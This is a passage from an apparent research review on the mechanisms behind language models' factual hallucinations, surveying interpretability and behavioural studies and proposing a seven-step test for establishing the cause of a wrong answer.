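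Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. Strongly inhibiting them in the Karpathy question strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. Activating them in the Batson question made Haiku invent a paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku failed to decline the Karpathy question because it recognised his name, even though it did not have the answer.

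This is good evidence that familiarity with a name can lead a model to answer without knowing the particular fact, but it's less clear that Haiku recalled nothing. Karpathy co-wrote another well-known paper with "ImageNet" in its title, so the model may have linked him to that paper but produced a more famous one instead. Lindsey and colleagues treat the answer as a plausible guess, and don't report whether Haiku could name any of his papers when asked in other ways. The intervention can't distinguish between these explanations, because strengthening the tendency to decline would block a wrongly recalled title as easily as a guess.

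Either way, it would be hard to predict this error from correct answers. Haiku's false answer about Karpathy depended on its known-answer features being active. Someone who studied only the Jordan question could discover that inhibiting these features makes Haiku hedge about a fact it knows, and would naturally infer that errors occur when the features fail.

Unfamiliar names can also cause what looks like a fault in answer extraction. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract attributes attend less to unknown entities than to known ones. Adding the unfamiliar-name feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known. A researcher comparing a fabrication with a correct answer might therefore see weak attention in the upper layers and blame extraction, when an earlier signal that the name was unfamiliar had caused it.

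The size of this effect varies between models. In Gemma 2 2B, the top unfamiliar-name feature lowered attention significantly more than 9 of 10 random features did. In Gemma 2 9B, the top feature beat only 1 of 10 random features, though the second-ranked feature beat 9.

### Do confidence and answers come from the same circuits?

A model could avoid many fabrications if it had a reliable internal measure of its uncertainty. Whether studies of correct recall can help us find such a measure depends partly on where the model computes it. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same parts of a model produce its answers and its uncertainty. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, most of which mainly require factual recall.

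To measure uncertainty, they had each model answer every question 32 times. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the share of correct answers from the model's last-layer state. If a model was right 15 times out of 32, the probe should output about 0.47.

They ran causal tracing on 100 questions from CounterFact, replacing the subject's embeddings with zeros instead of adding noise. As they restored each internal state, they tracked both the probability $m$ of the right answer and the probe's output $p$. If the two depend on the same parts of the model, a restoration should bring both back by the same proportion:

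$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This rule predicted the probability of the right answer well, with an $R^2$ above 0.6 in most cases, where 1 would be perfect. In a second experiment, Teplica and colleagues removed single attention or MLP layers to test whether the layers that mattered for accuracy also mattered for the probe. The fit was weaker, with a median $R^2$ of 0.33, but it was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Removing random groups of layers gave a similar result. They conclude that the components that matter for accuracy and those that matter for the probe are largely but not entirely the same.

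I think this result is weaker than it sounds. The probe reads the model's final state, which comes after everything that determines the answer, so damage to recall would probably affect the probe too. The ablations also removed whole layers, so two separate mechanisms in the same layer would look like a shared one. The researchers trained the probe, so it shows that the final state contains information about whether the answer is right, but not that the model uses this information to decide whether to decline.

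The result is therefore compatible with the separate "can't answer" features in Haiku, because signs of uncertainty could arise during recall and other features could then turn them into a refusal.

The tracing experiment also left out the errors most relevant here. Teplica and colleagues kept only questions for which the model gave the first token of the right answer a probability above 5%, because below that there is almost no correct answer to restore. One question they excluded was about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, which the model got wrong with high confidence. They suggest that in some such cases the probe may follow the path of the wrong answer. It would then measure how strongly the model supports its leading answer, whether or not that answer is true.

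Ferrando and colleagues compared natural errors with correct answers in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. They excluded refusals and looked for features that differed just before the model began to answer. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, where guessing would get 0.5. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a cause that "remains under investigation". The model thus had some internal sign that an answer might be wrong and gave the answer anyway. But with an AUROC of 0.73, the sign is often missing when the model is wrong, or present when it is right.

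### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

A confident wrong answer isn't always a fabrication. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected errors on questions that the same model could answer correctly. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Simhi and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it gave the exact right answer in all six attempts, one using its most probable tokens and five with some randomness. They then asked the question again after a short introduction. In one version, the user describes a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, take a test that they only need to pass, and Bob, the weaker student, tries his best to answer.

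Most answers stayed correct. After Simhi and colleagues removed doubtful cases, errors made up between about 2% and 20% of the remaining answers, depending on the model, dataset and introduction. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and counted an error as confident if it scored above the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers on that measure. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were confident.

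These errors were also fairly consistent across the two introductions. For each model and dataset, Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions that produced high-certainty errors under both introductions by the number that did so under at least one. With the probability measure, this overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors. In the base models, however, low-certainty errors overlapped almost as much (for Gemma on TriviaQA, 19% compared with 23% for high-certainty errors), so most of that consistency doesn't depend on high certainty.

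The published examples suggest that some answers marked wrong are actually right, since two of the six are defensible. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The dataset's answer is "biodiversity", but Gemma answered "species richness", which is the standard term. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The dataset's answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but Gemma answered Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018 remake.

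Two other errors look like cases of competing answers. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, Mistral's chat model named J.K. Rowling instead of the publisher, Scholastic, with a probability of 0.99. When asked who wrote a song, Llama named its singer, Miley Cyrus. Both models gave a name closely linked with the subject but not by the relation in the question.

The introductions may also have caused some of the errors. A model continuing a story about Bob, a weak student, could give a wrong answer because Bob plausibly would. Since the prompts were unusual in this way, the frequency of these errors is weak evidence of how often models make them in ordinary use.

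Still, the knowledge test is a practical way to separate two kinds of confident error. If a model consistently answers the plain question correctly, a later wrong answer can't be due to a missing fact. If it never gives the right answer under any wording, and its wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, fabrication is more likely. A consistent wrong answer could instead be a falsehood learned in training, which Simhi and colleagues leave for future work. The distinction matters for repairs because declining is the best a model can do when it has no answer, but it deprives the user of a correct answer when the model could have given one.

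Probability alone isn't enough to make this distinction, and it seems to be a worse guide in chat models. With the school-project introduction, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

### Why base models need a different account

A base model has been pretrained to predict text but not fine-tuned to act as an assistant. When it names a sport for Michael Batkin, it is doing what its training rewarded. Text containing "plays the sport of" nearly always continues with a sport, even when the name is obscure, and almost never with an admission of ignorance. The best prediction for an unknown name therefore spreads probability across common sports, and when the model generates text from that prediction, it names a specific one.

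For a base model, we only need to explain why one guess scored higher than the others. The wording of the prompt, the sound of the name, or a similar entity may contribute. For a chat model, we also need to explain why training it to decline didn't prevent the guess. Cheang and colleagues found a large group of unassociated errors, and what we need to explain about them depends on whether a base model or a chat model made them.

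The two accounts overlap, because part of the mechanism for declining seems to come from pretraining. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusal in the chat model. They suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If that is right, a base model can already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but pretraining does little to make it decline when a name is unfamiliar.

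The two responses about Batkin are only indirect evidence for this difference. Both came from the same fine-tuned Haiku, one with the conversation format and one without, so they show that the format matters but not what fine-tuning changed.

Training incentives explain fabrication at another level. Lindsey and colleagues trace it to pretraining, which rewards plausible guesses. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the incentive continues afterwards, because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats declining. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

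$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

This may explain why models in general fabricate so readily, and it suggests changing how we score them. It can't explain a particular error, because the same training shaped Haiku's responses about both researchers, yet Haiku invented an answer only for Karpathy.

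## What have studies that start from real errors found?

A question that a model gets right usually differs in many ways from one that it gets wrong. One subject may be better known, and one answer may be longer or contain rarer words. Yu, Cao and colleagues compared errors about some facts with correct answers about others, so any of these differences could have affected their measurements.

Researchers can reduce this problem by holding part of the comparison constant. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) compares a model's internal states when the experimenter makes it continue with a correct token and with a matched incorrect one. These errors are induced, so the results don't cover errors that the model makes freely. To study natural errors, researchers can hold the fact constant and vary the prompt's wording until the model gets the fact right with one prompt and wrong with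 another.

### The same fact in two wordings

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, used this design with Llama-2 Chat (7 billion parameters). They wrote three or four wordings for each relation in CounterFact, which gave more than 30,000 prompts, and looked for facts that the model got right with one wording and wrong with another. In their illustration, the model completes "The capital of Canada is the city of" with "Ottawa", but names Toronto when the prompt begins with a question.

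One correct answer suggests that the model has stored the fact, but it could also be a lucky guess. Lucky guesses are more likely for relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a place belongs to.

Jiang and colleagues read the state at the last token of each prompt with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer. They tracked the right answer on both prompts and the wrong output on the failing one. The table shows how often each token ranked high in the logit-lens readings. The figures seem to be peak rates before the output layer, averaged over relations.

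| Token | Prompt | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Successful | 77.57% | 93.21% |
| Right answer | Failing | 31.28% | 56.71% |
| Wrong output | Failing | 68.04% | 92.70% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors occur because the model fails to extract the right answer in the middle layers. But part of the gap between 78% and 31% follows from how they sorted the prompts. The last states before the output closely resemble the output, so the right answer is bound to rank high there on prompts that the model gets right. The 31% is also a substantial share. In these cases the right answer ranked first at some point and then dropped, which looks more like competition between answers than a failure to retrieve the right one.

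The experiments on individual components also suggest a mixture. On successful prompts, attention and the MLPs both promoted the right answer at around layer 20 of 32. On failing prompts, they promoted it less, and the MLPs in the last layers suppressed it and promoted the wrong output. Jiang and colleagues found that deleting sublayer outputs at the subject's position had little effect on the wrong outputs. They suggest that the model processes the question poorly, extracts too little about the subject, and then ranks another token higher.

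But many of the wrong outputs weren't wrong facts. Jiang and colleagues sorted a sample of about 200 by hand and found 109 incorrect entities, 38 expressions of uncertainty and 57 irrelevant continuations. For example, a model completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information", which isn't a misremembered fact. We would expect a phrase like this to depend very little on the subject, so the non-answers could explain part of the difference between the averages for right and wrong outputs.

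### When does a wrong answer appear?

In the tuned-lens readings, right answers mostly emerged at around layer 20, while wrong outputs were often visible earlier. Jiang and colleagues used this difference to build an error detector. They gave a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, the probability of the model's output token at every layer, so the detector doesn't need the right answer. With readings from both lenses, it correctly classified 87.9% of outputs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, 87.8% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama, 86.5% for OPT-6.7B and 82.2% for Pythia-6.9B.

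These figures may overstate how well the detector would work on new facts. Jiang and colleagues chose the test cases at random, so the training data could include the same facts in different wording. They also don't compare the detector with the model's final probability for its answer, which is a much simpler signal.

Wrong outputs may also appear early because some begin with common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and found that early layers favour common tokens on all kinds of text. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. An output that begins with a common word such as "not" could therefore seem to emerge early whether or not recall had failed. Nobody has tested how much of the difference this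 explains.

Gupta and colleagues mainly studied correct recall. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. They put errors in an appendix because it's hard to tell where a wrong answer ends, or whether it is an answer at all. For example, a model could continue "The capital of USA is" with "New York" or "the best city in the world". They used Gemini 2.5 to pick out the continuations that stated a wrong fact and mark where each one ended.

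In these errors, later tokens still tended to emerge at earlier layers than the first token. But multi-token wrong answers didn't require more layers than single-token ones, although multi-token right answers had. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. However, they didn't match the right and wrong answers for how common their words were, so the wrong answers may just have been more common names.

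Other work gives little reason to expect one pattern across layers that identifies errors. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested whether models settle on wrong answers at later layers than on right ones. Of the correlations it reports, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.3, which means that being wrong explained less than a tenth of the variation. (A token can be visible early and still take the lead late, so this doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues.)

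*TriLens* (2026) presents a detector based on how spread out the predictions are at each layer, and found that the most informative layer depends on the questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was layer 4 on one dataset and layer 27 on two others. Even at the best layer, the AUROC for this measure was between 0.63 and 0.86 across two models.

### Moving support from a successful prompt to a failing one

Comparing two runs doesn't show which of their differences matter. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) added interventions to the same-fact design. They used PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities of varying popularity, to test eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

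Ruscio and Thompson first asked whether the right answer was readable in the middle layers when the model got the question wrong. An answer counted as readable if its first token outscored those of up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation, so a birthplace had to outscore other birthplaces. Yu and colleagues had no such baseline. Ruscio and Thompson also used three reading methods and compared their trained probe with one trained on random labels. They found that the right answer was readable in a substantial share of the errors.

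They then tested how much support the right answer lacked. Let $h$ be the final state before the output, $u$ the direction in that state which raises the right answer's first token, and $\pi$ the current strength of the state in that direction. They changed the state to

$$h' = h + (T - \pi)\,u$$

where $T$ is the median strength in the model's own successful answers. In most of the models, this was enough to put the right first token ahead in the majority of errors. In most of the remaining cases, the original wrong token still won.

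This is close to the test that would distinguish weak support for the right answer from a strong rival, as in the example of Honolulu and Chicago. Most of the errors look like cases of weak support, and a minority look like cases of an unusually strong rival. But the median comes from answers about other facts, and half of all successful answers have less support than that. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that editing the final state also can't show where in the network the shortfall arose.

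To look earlier in the model's computation, the study searched for facts that the model got right with one prompt format and wrong with another. It copied last-token states from the successful run into the failing one and, as a control, copied in states from prompts about other facts. The state entering the last quarter of the layers carried support for the right answer, as did the outputs of the late MLPs. Late attention had less consistent effects. Attention may still extract the answer, but finish doing so before the late layers.

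When the edits to the final state corrected the first token, most of the full answers were still wrong. A wrong answer can begin with the right token, as when a model names the wrong "John".

The paper also corrects an earlier version, in which a processing mistake normalised the final state twice and distorted several numbers and one conclusion. In a check of 50 questions per model, the twice-normalised state gave the model's top token only 16% to 88% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. Researchers therefore need to confirm that an internal measurement reproduces the model's output before using it to explain errors.

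### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

Researchers can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, but they can ask the same model about a fact in several ways. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted to separate facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but can't recall (lost keys).

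They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers to each question. If $c$ of the answers are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

and the model passes if $g$ is above 0.5.

Two of the tests measure whether a model has encoded a fact. In both, the model receives the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. It then has to complete the sentence in one test and answer a question about it in the other. Passing either test counts as having encoded the fact. To count as knowing the fact, the model has to correctly answer all four questions that come without the passage. The answer to two of them is the object, such as the club where Oasis played their first show. The other two are reversed, so the answer is the band that played its first show at that club.

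The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% directly, and 11% to 12% even with thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer). Smaller models more often failed to encode the fact. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts classed as encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. If the tests were equally hard and a model passed each one for 90% of the facts, independently of the others, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%.

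Real results aren't independent, and some questions were clearly harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when questions asked for the object, and 74% when they asked in reverse. It therefore failed on about 17% in the usual direction.

Rare facts were harder to recall too. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. The strict definition may again magnify the difference, since a model that independently passed each question 89% of the time for the first group and 96% for the second would have almost the same recall rates.

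The encoding test helps predict what a model can recall with thinking. Models trained to use thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but hadn't recalled directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This is good evidence that the test measures more than luck, although facts that fail it may also be harder in other ways.

So "encoded" means that the model's weights and the original passage together are enough to produce the answer, not that the name alone could lead to it. The passage may bring back a memorised sequence of words, rule out other answers, or identify the entity, for instance by describing Clara Voss as a chemist. A "recall failure" in this study could therefore be a competing answer, wrong-entity retrieval or weak extraction, and Calderon and colleagues don't try to tell these apart.

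### Supplying the first token

Another way to test whether a model can produce a missing fact is to start the answer for it. In a second paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the right answer and let them continue. The main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, so that the cue wasn't the whole answer.

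On three English datasets, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. In 13 of the 16 models, it corrected 40% to 50%. These figures need not conflict with Ruscio and Thompson's result that most full answers stay wrong after the first token is right, because the cue left at least half of the errors uncorrected.

A cue contains information, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. If we know that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", we can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues used several controls to measure this effect:

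- A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered it, and a generic opening phrase made no difference.
- They checked whether the model could already have started the answer correctly. For 57% of the errors of Llama-3.1 8B, none of its likely first tokens could begin the right answer. The cue corrected 40.4% of these, compared with 54.0% of the rest.
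- They let the model reason its way to an answer 16 times without a cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 59% of all its errors.

Sok and colleagues used the most careful control. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city, and gave each question both the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. Because each token was the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other, a token that is easy to continue in any context couldn't bias the result.

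In the four models Sok and colleagues tested this way, either cue made the model change most of its answers. But the model continued more confidently from the right cue in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they kept the continuation the model was more confident in, Llama-3.1 8B got 25.3% of the questions right. Choosing at random would have given about 15%, half the accuracy with the right cue, because the wrong cue almost never led to a right answer.

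This is fairly good evidence that the cue does more than narrow the options. The right start may still just fit the question better. For instance, the start of a Japanese surname may be easier to continue in a question about Japan, even if the model hasn't learned which author is correct. The models also couldn't find the right start on their own. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B compare continuations from 36 possible first characters, it usually chose its own wrong answer.

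A high probability for the right first token can also be misleading. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* that in 16% to 47% of errors, instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer. The share rose with model size. But in about 80% of these cases, the model chose such a token and then continued with a wrong answer, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith".

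The other cases made up only 3% to 10% of all errors, but they include a cause outside the recall pathway. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 24% to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C", but 31% to "Mos", which begins a different answer. The right answer had a higher total probability, 49%, but lost because it was split between several spellings.

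Yeom and colleagues found the same pattern on average. In Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest right token had a probability of 0.26 in these errors and 0.78 in correct answers. This comparison exaggerates the role of splitting, though, because a wrong token was stronger than every right one in each of these errors, so no right token could have had more than half of the probability. In larger instruction-tuned models, the split mostly disappeared and a single wrong token was stronger.

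### Errors that disappear when the question changes

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* classifies errors by whether asking differently corrects them. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with up to 30 rephrasings of each question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. If any of these produced the right answer, the error counted as a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, it counted as a confabulation. (This is broader than fabrication, because it also covers a false belief that the model learned in training.)

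The results depended heavily on whether one of the instructions invited the model to say that it didn't know:

| | Corrected by asking differently | Always wrong, never uncertain | Never right, sometimes uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With the invitation | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The share of corrected errors hardly changed, but most of the confabulations became expressions of uncertainty. A researcher who used only the first set of instructions would try to explain many confident errors that the same model would have hedged if allowed to.

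"Corrected" is also a weak standard, since one right answer is enough. For the median question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of the rephrasings correctly and Llama 13%. A model that guesses with a 5% chance of being right each time will be right at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time, and in thirty attempts about 79% of the time. These figures don't apply directly, because a model's attempts aren't independent, but they show why a correct answer to one of many rephrasings is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than correct answers to nearly all of them.

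Trying more rephrasings can only move errors into the corrected group, so the paper treats the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how many facts the model can't reach. It reports that the labels become fairly stable after about ten rephrasings.

### Errors that were never errors

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, studied an apparent large loss of factual knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, and its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The scoring used exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text matches a listed answer. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the model did about as well as before fine-tuning.

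They then examined 300 questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and apparently got wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of these, the output was too long or had the wrong format. The rest included wrong entities, refusals and correct answers that the scoring had rejected for other reasons. A separate language model agreed with 97.3% of the labels.

Adding four example questions and answers to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. Even if that included every case of wrong format, it also included at least 38 of the other 68.

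We can't estimate from these 300 cases how common mislabelled errors are in general, because Chen and colleagues chose facts the model had known and used a fine-tuned model that had learned to give long answers. But if someone had treated all 300 as failures of recall and compared the model's internals before and after fine-tuning, they would probably have found a real difference, mostly the one that makes answers longer.

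The same problem has come up in several studies of natural errors. Yu and colleagues counted "Russia" as a wrong birthplace for Nabokov, Simhi and colleagues counted "species richness" as an error, and almost half of the outputs that Jiang and colleagues sorted by hand weren't wrong entities. Before explaining an error, researchers have to check that the output answers the question, that it is false, and that the dataset's answer is right. For studies of misremembered facts, it also helps to set aside refusals and irrelevant text, since they may have different causes.

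### Recoverable answers and hidden causes

Rephrasing, thinking and first-token cues show that a model could produce the right answer under other conditions, but not why it failed to do so the first time. In the earlier example about Obama's birthplace, the model could answer Chicago instead of Honolulu either because Chicago was unusually strong or because extraction was weak. Starting the answer with "Hon" rules out Chicago in both cases, and a new wording that favours Honolulu could also correct both.

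Rewording the question could even remove the cause of the error by accident. If the model had mistaken Clara Voss for Martin Voss, a rephrased question that happened to fit a chemist better might lead it to the right person, and the corrected answer would look the same as a repaired extraction failure.

These behavioural results can still rule out a missing fact as the cause of an error, provided that the model reliably answers correctly when the question is reworded and the controls make guessing unlikely. But failing every test doesn't show that the fact is missing, because the model might answer correctly with a prompt that nobody has tried.

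This table compares some of the main studies of correct recall and of errors. It's a selection, so the mix of studies here doesn't show how common each type is in the field.

| Study | Cases | Measures | Does it explain the specific wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Correct answers, and errors induced with noise | Internal | No |
| Geva and colleagues | Correct answers | Internal | No errors studied |
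| Chughtai and colleagues | Mostly correct answers | Internal | No, but it shows that wrong answers receive support |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mostly correct answers, some natural errors | Internal | No |
| *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* | Induced errors | Internal | No |
| Ortu and colleagues | Errors induced by a false statement in the prompt | Internal | Yes, the model copied it |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Natural errors | Internal | No |
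| Cheang and colleagues | Natural errors | Internal | No |
| Biran and colleagues | Natural errors on two-step questions | Internal | No |
| Zhang, Geng and colleagues | Natural errors, mainly in choosing between two names | Internal | For some errors |
| Lindsey and colleagues | A few natural responses | Internal | Partly: why the model answered, but not why it chose that answer |
| Jiang and colleagues | Natural errors on facts the model also got right | Internal | Partly: which layers promoted it, but not why |
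| Ruscio and Thompson | Natural errors | Internal | Partly: how far ahead it was, but not why |
| Yeom and colleagues | Natural errors | Mainly output probabilities | Partly: split support for the right answer in some cases |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Natural errors, and errors induced by unbalanced training data | Behavioural | Partly: it fits a more common pattern |
| Calderon and colleagues | Natural errors | Behavioural | No |
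| Sok and colleagues | Natural errors | Behavioural | No |
| *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* | Natural errors | Behavioural | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Apparent errors after fine-tuning | Behavioural | Most were problems of format |

The clearest explanation of why a model gave a specific wrong answer comes from cases where the prompt contained that answer. The most detailed account of natural errors is about how a model chooses between two names in a sentence, not how it misremembers a fact.

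## What would show that a proposed cause is the real one?

Clara Voss, the invented chemist from the earlier example, was born in Vienna. Suppose a model completes "Clara Voss was born in" with "Oslo", the birthplace of the better-known Martin Voss. Suppose also that Clara received a famous prize in Oslo, so she has her own link to the city. Any of the five causes discussed so far could produce this answer, and we can tell them apart only where they would have different effects.

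### One wrong answer, five possible causes

| Suspected cause | What the internal states should contain | Change that should correct the error | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak subject enrichment | The state at "Voss" favours few facts about Clara | Strengthening what the early MLPs add at "Voss", which should also improve other answers about her | Vienna and other facts about Clara are as readable there as in comparable correct answers |
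| Failed extraction | Vienna is readable at "Voss", but late attention moves less of it than usual to the end of the prompt | Giving the late heads their usual attention to "Voss" | Vienna has normal support at the end of the prompt |
| Competing answer | Vienna has normal support, and Oslo has unusually strong support as a fact about Clara | Removing only Oslo's extra support | Vienna's support is weak, or a third city wins once Oslo loses its extra support |
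| Wrong-entity retrieval | The state at "Voss" favours several facts about Martin, such as the violin | Replacing Martin's identity with Clara's in the early layers, which should change other answers too | Martin's other attributes get no more support than those of an unrelated violinist |
| Fabrication | Facts about Clara are no more readable than they would be for an invented name | Nothing should produce Vienna except supplying it, though strengthening the signal for unfamiliar names may make a chat model decline | The model reliably answers "Vienna" in other wordings |

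Words like "few" and "unusually" only mean something relative to correct answers about similar people. The reading method also needs to be checked on those correct answers, as with Patchscopes.

Weak enrichment and fabrication are the hardest causes to tell apart, because in both cases the model's representation at "Voss" contains little information about Clara. They differ in whether the model has stored her birthplace at all, which can be settled only if the model reliably gives the right answer when the prompt is worded differently.

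### A test in seven steps

No single row of the table is enough to establish a cause. A convincing test would go roughly like this:

1. Check that the errors are natural, that the answers are false, and that the dataset's answers are right.
2. Pair each error with a correct answer about the same relation and an equally well-known subject, with a similar gap between the model's top two answers.
3. Measure the suspected component during the error itself and compare it with the paired success.
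4. Explain why the model answered "Oslo", and not only why it missed "Vienna".
5. Return the component to its normal value and see whether the error disappears.
6. Make the reverse change in a success, no larger than the difference found in step 3, and see whether the same kind of wrong answer appears.
7. Fix the choice of component, layer and strength, then repeat the test on errors that played no part in those choices.

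The third step has to come before the fifth. If the late attention heads behave the same way during the error as they do in comparable successes, they haven't failed, even if changing them would produce "Vienna". Measuring the component across many errors also shows how often it fails, which a knockout experiment can't show.

Sometimes the best pair is two wordings of the same fact. Suppose the model gets "Clara Voss was born in" wrong but "Clara Voss is a native of" right. The states at "Voss" are identical in both runs, because the wordings differ only after the name. Weak enrichment may have made the fact fragile in both, but it can't explain why only one failed. The same goes for any confusion with Martin that is already complete at "Voss". To test these two causes, the wordings have to differ before the name.

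For the fourth step, Zhang and colleagues say a circuit must reproduce the exact wrong answer, but they don't treat this as sufficient. A component that pushed every answer towards "Oslo" would also reproduce this error, so the explanation should also predict when the model *doesn't* answer "Oslo".

In the sixth step, the expected answer depends on the suspected cause. To recreate wrong-entity retrieval, we could take another little-known person who has a famous namesake and whose birthplace the model gets right, and insert the namesake's identity. The model should then name the namesake's birthplace. If it names a random city, the change has only damaged recall.

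None of the studies of misremembered facts in the earlier sections seems to complete all seven steps. The study of the two-name task comes closest, with natural errors, matched margins, exact wrong answers and a fresh test set.

### Why a successful repair is weak evidence

Suppose we take the layer 30 state at the end of the prompt from a run that answers "Vienna" and copy it into the run that answers "Oslo". The second run will probably then answer "Vienna" too, whichever of the five causes made it answer "Oslo", because the copied state already contains the result of identifying Clara, enriching her name and extracting the city.

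Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", even though the circuit also needs the attention head, because the restored output comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

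A repair can also overcome a rival simply by strengthening the right answer, as the fine-tuning by Yu and colleagues may have done.

Model editing gives the best-known evidence that a place where a change works need not be the place where the model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced how much of the right answer's lost probability the MLPs around each layer could restore. They then inserted a false answer $o'$ by editing one layer with ROME, the editing method from the original causal-tracing study, and scored the edit as

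$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o') - p_{\text{before}}(o')}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o')}$$

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the false answer's probability as far as possible.

If tracing shows which layer to edit, edits should work better where the tracing effect is strong. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

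The edits were so successful that tracing had little variation to predict. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left 41.5% for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

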